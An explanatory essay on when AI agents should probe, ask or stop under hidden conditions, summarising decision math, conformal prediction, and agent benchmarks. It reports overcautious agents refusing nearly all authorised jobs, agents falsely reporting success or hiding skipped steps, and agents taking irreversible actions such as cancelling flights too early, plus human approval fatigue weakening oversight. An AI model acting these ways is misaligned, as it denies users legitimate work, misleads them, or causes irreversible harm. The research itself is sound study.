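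Continuing to investigate can make an agent less accurate, as it did for the monitored agent in a version where the rule changed only after the machine had lit up five times. The plain agent usually answered before the change and was right in all 50 runs. The monitored agent kept testing, triggered the change in 27 runs and was right in only 42. The example is artificial because the testing caused the change, but extra checks on a real system also take time and can have side effects.

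Lowering the share of changed environments to a realistic level also makes the model less likely to learn to adapt. If 1% of the locks were broken instead of 5%, the run with groups of 4 would have only about 10 successful groups, and its chance of learning to switch would fall from 69% to 10%. Developers could start with many changed environments, so that the model learns how to adapt, and then continue with a realistic share, so that it learns when not to. In the game, training with 5% broken locks made hasty switching less common, which is some reason to expect this to work, but these experiments didn't test such a schedule.

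## Checking, asking or stopping when the conditions are uncertain

An agent that suspects a hidden condition can look for more evidence, ask somebody or stop, instead of immediately choosing between its usual action and a different one. Each of these options has drawbacks, so the agent has to judge when the benefits outweigh them.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that deleting the old rows is worth 1 if the database is a test copy and −100 if it is live. Leaving the rows alone is worth 0. A check that settles the matter, such as looking up when somebody last wrote to the database, costs 0.05. Let p be the probability that the database is live. Then the two plans are worth

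delete at once: (1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p,

check first: (1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.95 − p.

At p = 2%, deleting at once is worth −1.02 and checking first is worth 0.93. Checking is better whenever

0.95 − p > 1 − 101p, or p > 0.0005.

The break-even probability is therefore 0.05%, or one database in 2,000, which is the cost of the check divided by the loss it prevents. If p is above 95%, the agent should leave the rows alone without checking, because the check's cost exceeds its expected benefit. The agent doesn't need a good estimate of p, because checking is the best choice anywhere between 0.05% and 95%, but it must have considered that the database might be live.

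Real checks make errors. Let s be the share of live databases that the check identifies, and f the share of test copies that it wrongly reports as live. Checking first is then worth

(1 − p)(1 − f) − 100p(1 − s) − 0.05.

With s = 90% and f = 5%, this is 0.68 at p = 2%, and the break-even probability rises to 0.11%. With s = 50%, it is −0.12, which is worse than leaving the rows alone. Passing this check lowers the probability of a live database only from 2% to about 1.1%, and deleting isn't worthwhile until that probability is below 1%. Repeating the check helps only if its errors are independent. For example, the agent learns nothing by rereading a "test" label that somebody forgot to update.

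A check can also do damage, for example if a heavy query locks a busy table. Suppose the check causes the full loss of 100 in 10% of live databases. At p = 2%, checking first is then worth 0.73 instead of 0.93, so the agent should prefer a harmless check if running it means a loss of less than 0.25.

### What each kind of caution requires

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
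| Read-only probe | An observation that differs between the environments | Both look the same, or the record is out of date |
| Reversible or limited first step | A way to undo it, and a sign of trouble in time | Nobody notices the damage until the backup is gone |
| Question to a person | Somebody who knows, is available and reads the question | The person guesses or approves out of habit |
| Refusal | Doing nothing is harmless | The job was urgent, or the agent has half finished it |

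A probe usually takes the least effort, so it makes sense to try it first. When no probe can help, the agent could move the rows to a holding area for a week and delete them if nobody complains. But people may open some data, such as tax files, only once a year, so a week without complaints is weak evidence that nobody needs the rows.

A question works best when it specifies what is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends a different response for each kind of gap. If a required detail is missing, the agent should ask for it. If the agent can't confirm the state of the system, it should run one limited check and hand over to a person if the check fails. If it lacks authority, it should describe exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval. In each case, the agent holds back the next command without abandoning the task.

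An agent can refuse safely only before it takes an irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight before they found that no suitable seat was available. They then reported the problem, but the user no longer had a flight.

Questions also lose value as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each instruction and supplied it at different points in the task. They argue that the value V(t) of an answer at time t obeys

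V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions that already depend on the missing information. This counts all actions equally, although one deletion can matter more than a hundred file reads.

In tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that received clarification a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% when clarification came three tenths of the way through and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as with no clarification (40%). When the missing information was an input, such as which data source to use, agents succeeded less often with very late clarification than with none (25% against 33%). Some of these figures come from only a handful of tasks. Late clarification can also help, as in software repairs, where learning about a constraint nine tenths of the way through still raised success from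 56% to 68%.

### Learning from a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

An ordinary learning algorithm tries every action and sees what works, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be final. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor instead. In each round t, the agent sees an input x_t and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does it. Let μ_t be the probability that the agent's action in round t avoids a catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, but it tries to maximise their product,

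μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

This goal is much stricter than requiring good average performance. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe per round becomes a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

The agent can't ask about everything, so advice about one input has to carry over to similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this assumption *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y is safe there, then

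|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. In words, following the advice for x′ when the input is x adds little risk if the two are close together. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the example of X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption requires a description of the X-rays that puts these two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know this description, but it must be able to tell how far the current input is from those it has asked about.

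Even with this assumption, an agent may have to ask questions constantly to stay safe. Suppose that the inputs fall into 10,000 groups, that advice about one group reveals nothing about the others, and that a wrong action has an average 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the groups. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. The general theorem shows that the worst-case regret of any algorithm approaches 1 if its number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

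The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor. It asks occasionally at random, and it also asks whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Learning the rule makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. If n numbers describe an input, then

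regret is at most of the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the number of questions is at most of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithm.

So as the number of rounds T grows, the total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks. But that share can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on it after a million rounds is 10% if n = 1 and 72% if n = 10. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to environments where each action affects later states and the agent must also earn rewards.

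These results assume that the mentor's choice depends only on input the agent also sees, so they don't solve the problem of hidden conditions. Suppose a mentor who knows which databases are live has told the agent to delete old rows in a test copy. If a live database looks identical to the agent, its distance from that case is zero, so the distance test gives the agent no reason to ask.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

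An agent can also ask when it can't narrow its options down to one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present KnowNo, which does this for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one.

KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for building a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − ε:

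1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five a probability.
2. People label the right option in N example scenarios. For each one, the system records κ, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. The system sorts these scores and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
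4. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 99 examples and ε = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so it is no larger than q at least 90% of the time. Whenever that happens, the right option is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a worse model produces larger sets and more questions.

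In kitchen tests, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it had the right plan 62% of the time. With help, it completed only 76% of the tasks, since the guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry out the plan. The guarantee also depends on people answering correctly.

The guarantee fails if the new scenarios differ from the examples. Suppose 95% of the databases in 400 examples are test copies, which should be deleted, and the rest are live databases, which should be archived. The model can't distinguish the two, and always gives deletion a probability of 98% and archiving 2%. The score κ is then 0.02 for test copies and 0.98 for live databases. With ε = 10%, q is 0.02, so the system keeps only deletion as an option and never asks for help. It is right 95% of the time on databases like those in the examples,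 which meets the 90% guarantee, but it deletes every live database. If half the databases at a new company are live, it is right only 50% of the time and still never asks.

A smaller ε would help here. With ε = 1%, q is 0.98, so the system keeps both options and asks every time. The choice of ε has to depend on how harmful a mistake would be, because a ruined database and a misplaced bowl count equally as errors under the guarantee.

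### Do agents ask when they should?

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests voice assistants for cars. A language model plays the driver, and the agent has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. In 90 of the 240 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a parameter or a result that the task needs, so the agent should admit that it can't do what the driver wants. In another 50, the request is ambiguous. For example, if the driver asks for a route to Paris and there are several, the agent should first look for a stored preference and ask only if it finds none. A needless question counts as a failure because it distracts the driver.

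The table shows the share of tasks that agents got right in all three attempts.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Something missing | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |

GPT-5 got 68% of the ambiguous tasks right at least once but only 36% every time, so it could often solve them but not reliably. About 90% of its failures on these tasks came from acting or asking before it had gathered the available information. When something was missing, GPT-4.1 often reported success for actions it hadn't taken, while GPT-5 more often failed to mention that it had skipped a step. Mistakes by the simulated driver, rather than the agent, lowered the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all five attempts by 6 to 9 percentage points.

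AgentAbstain tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means that it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini was right in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should hold back, while Claude was right in 76.5% and 79.0%.

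In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents that wrongly went ahead had already received the decisive information from a tool. Agents also refused about equally often whether or not the task would change anything, so they didn't seem to consider how serious a mistake would be. Like most of the earlier benchmarks, this one doesn't include harmless oddities, so it doesn't test whether agents stop too readily.

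Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score the questions themselves. Each of their 300 programming and database tasks has several gaps that only a person can fill. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that address a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that it asks about. Their score combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

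An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. An agent fails a task if it misses even one gap.

Claude found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss many. But the results on timing show that some answers lose most of their value early in the task, so the agent has to explore quickly without committing to an approach. In 300 sessions where agents could ask whenever they liked, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When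 GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, they asked their first question about halfway through on average, which is too late to clarify an unclear goal.

Training can improve how models ask clarifying questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 for each question that addressed an information gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompts alone made models ask about every request or ask vague questions. Their training rewards each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and uses a separate reward to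 teach the model when to ask.

### When caution makes an agent useless

Tests show that an agent that keeps stopping may be useless, and that people who get too many questions may approve everything without reading it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave agents 120 scenarios in which they should pause and 24 in which the user had already supplied everything needed. They compared an ordinary agent, one prompted to be cautious, and one with a *checkpoint*, a separate program that inspects each command before it runs. The checkpoint looks for missing details, confirms the state of the system, and has another model judge whether the user authorised the action.

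| Model | Version | Paused when it should | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Cautious prompt | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Checkpoint | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 62% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cautious prompt | 76% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Checkpoint | 90% | 79% |

The cautious prompt made GPT-4o refuse 23 of the 24 authorised jobs. This supports the objection, but the checkpoint made agents both safer and more useful, which suggests that the problem is indiscriminate caution. Both Gemini models acted more often with the cautious prompt, so a general prompt doesn't always backfire. The checkpoint's advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers designed the scenarios around the same three kinds of gap that it checks for. It also may not help with a hidden condition, since a user who says "yes, delete the old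 records" has authorised the command even if they wrongly believe that the agent is in the test copy.

Careless approval is harder to solve. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes people who stop paying close attention after many requests. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports that people in a test by Anthropic stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

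A person who approves commands is an imperfect check, so we can put these rates into the earlier formula. Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the person never blocks a safe command, and 2% of databases are live. Asking is then worth −0.73 at the start of a session and −0.97 after 50 requests, compared with −1.02 for deleting without asking. By then asking is only slightly better than deleting without asking, and refusing would be much better than either.

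One response is to automate the review. In the same test, a classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. At that rate, a review would be worth 0.71 if it raised no false alarms. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because automatic review lets its agents work for longer without interruption. A person or program that sees only the command can't tell a live database from a test copy.

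The agent could also ask less often, only when a probe indicates a live database. The person would then have a much better reason to read each question. An agent as accurate as the careful one in the earlier comparison would ask about 65 of 1,000 jobs, but it would still go ahead without asking in four of the 20 harmful cases.
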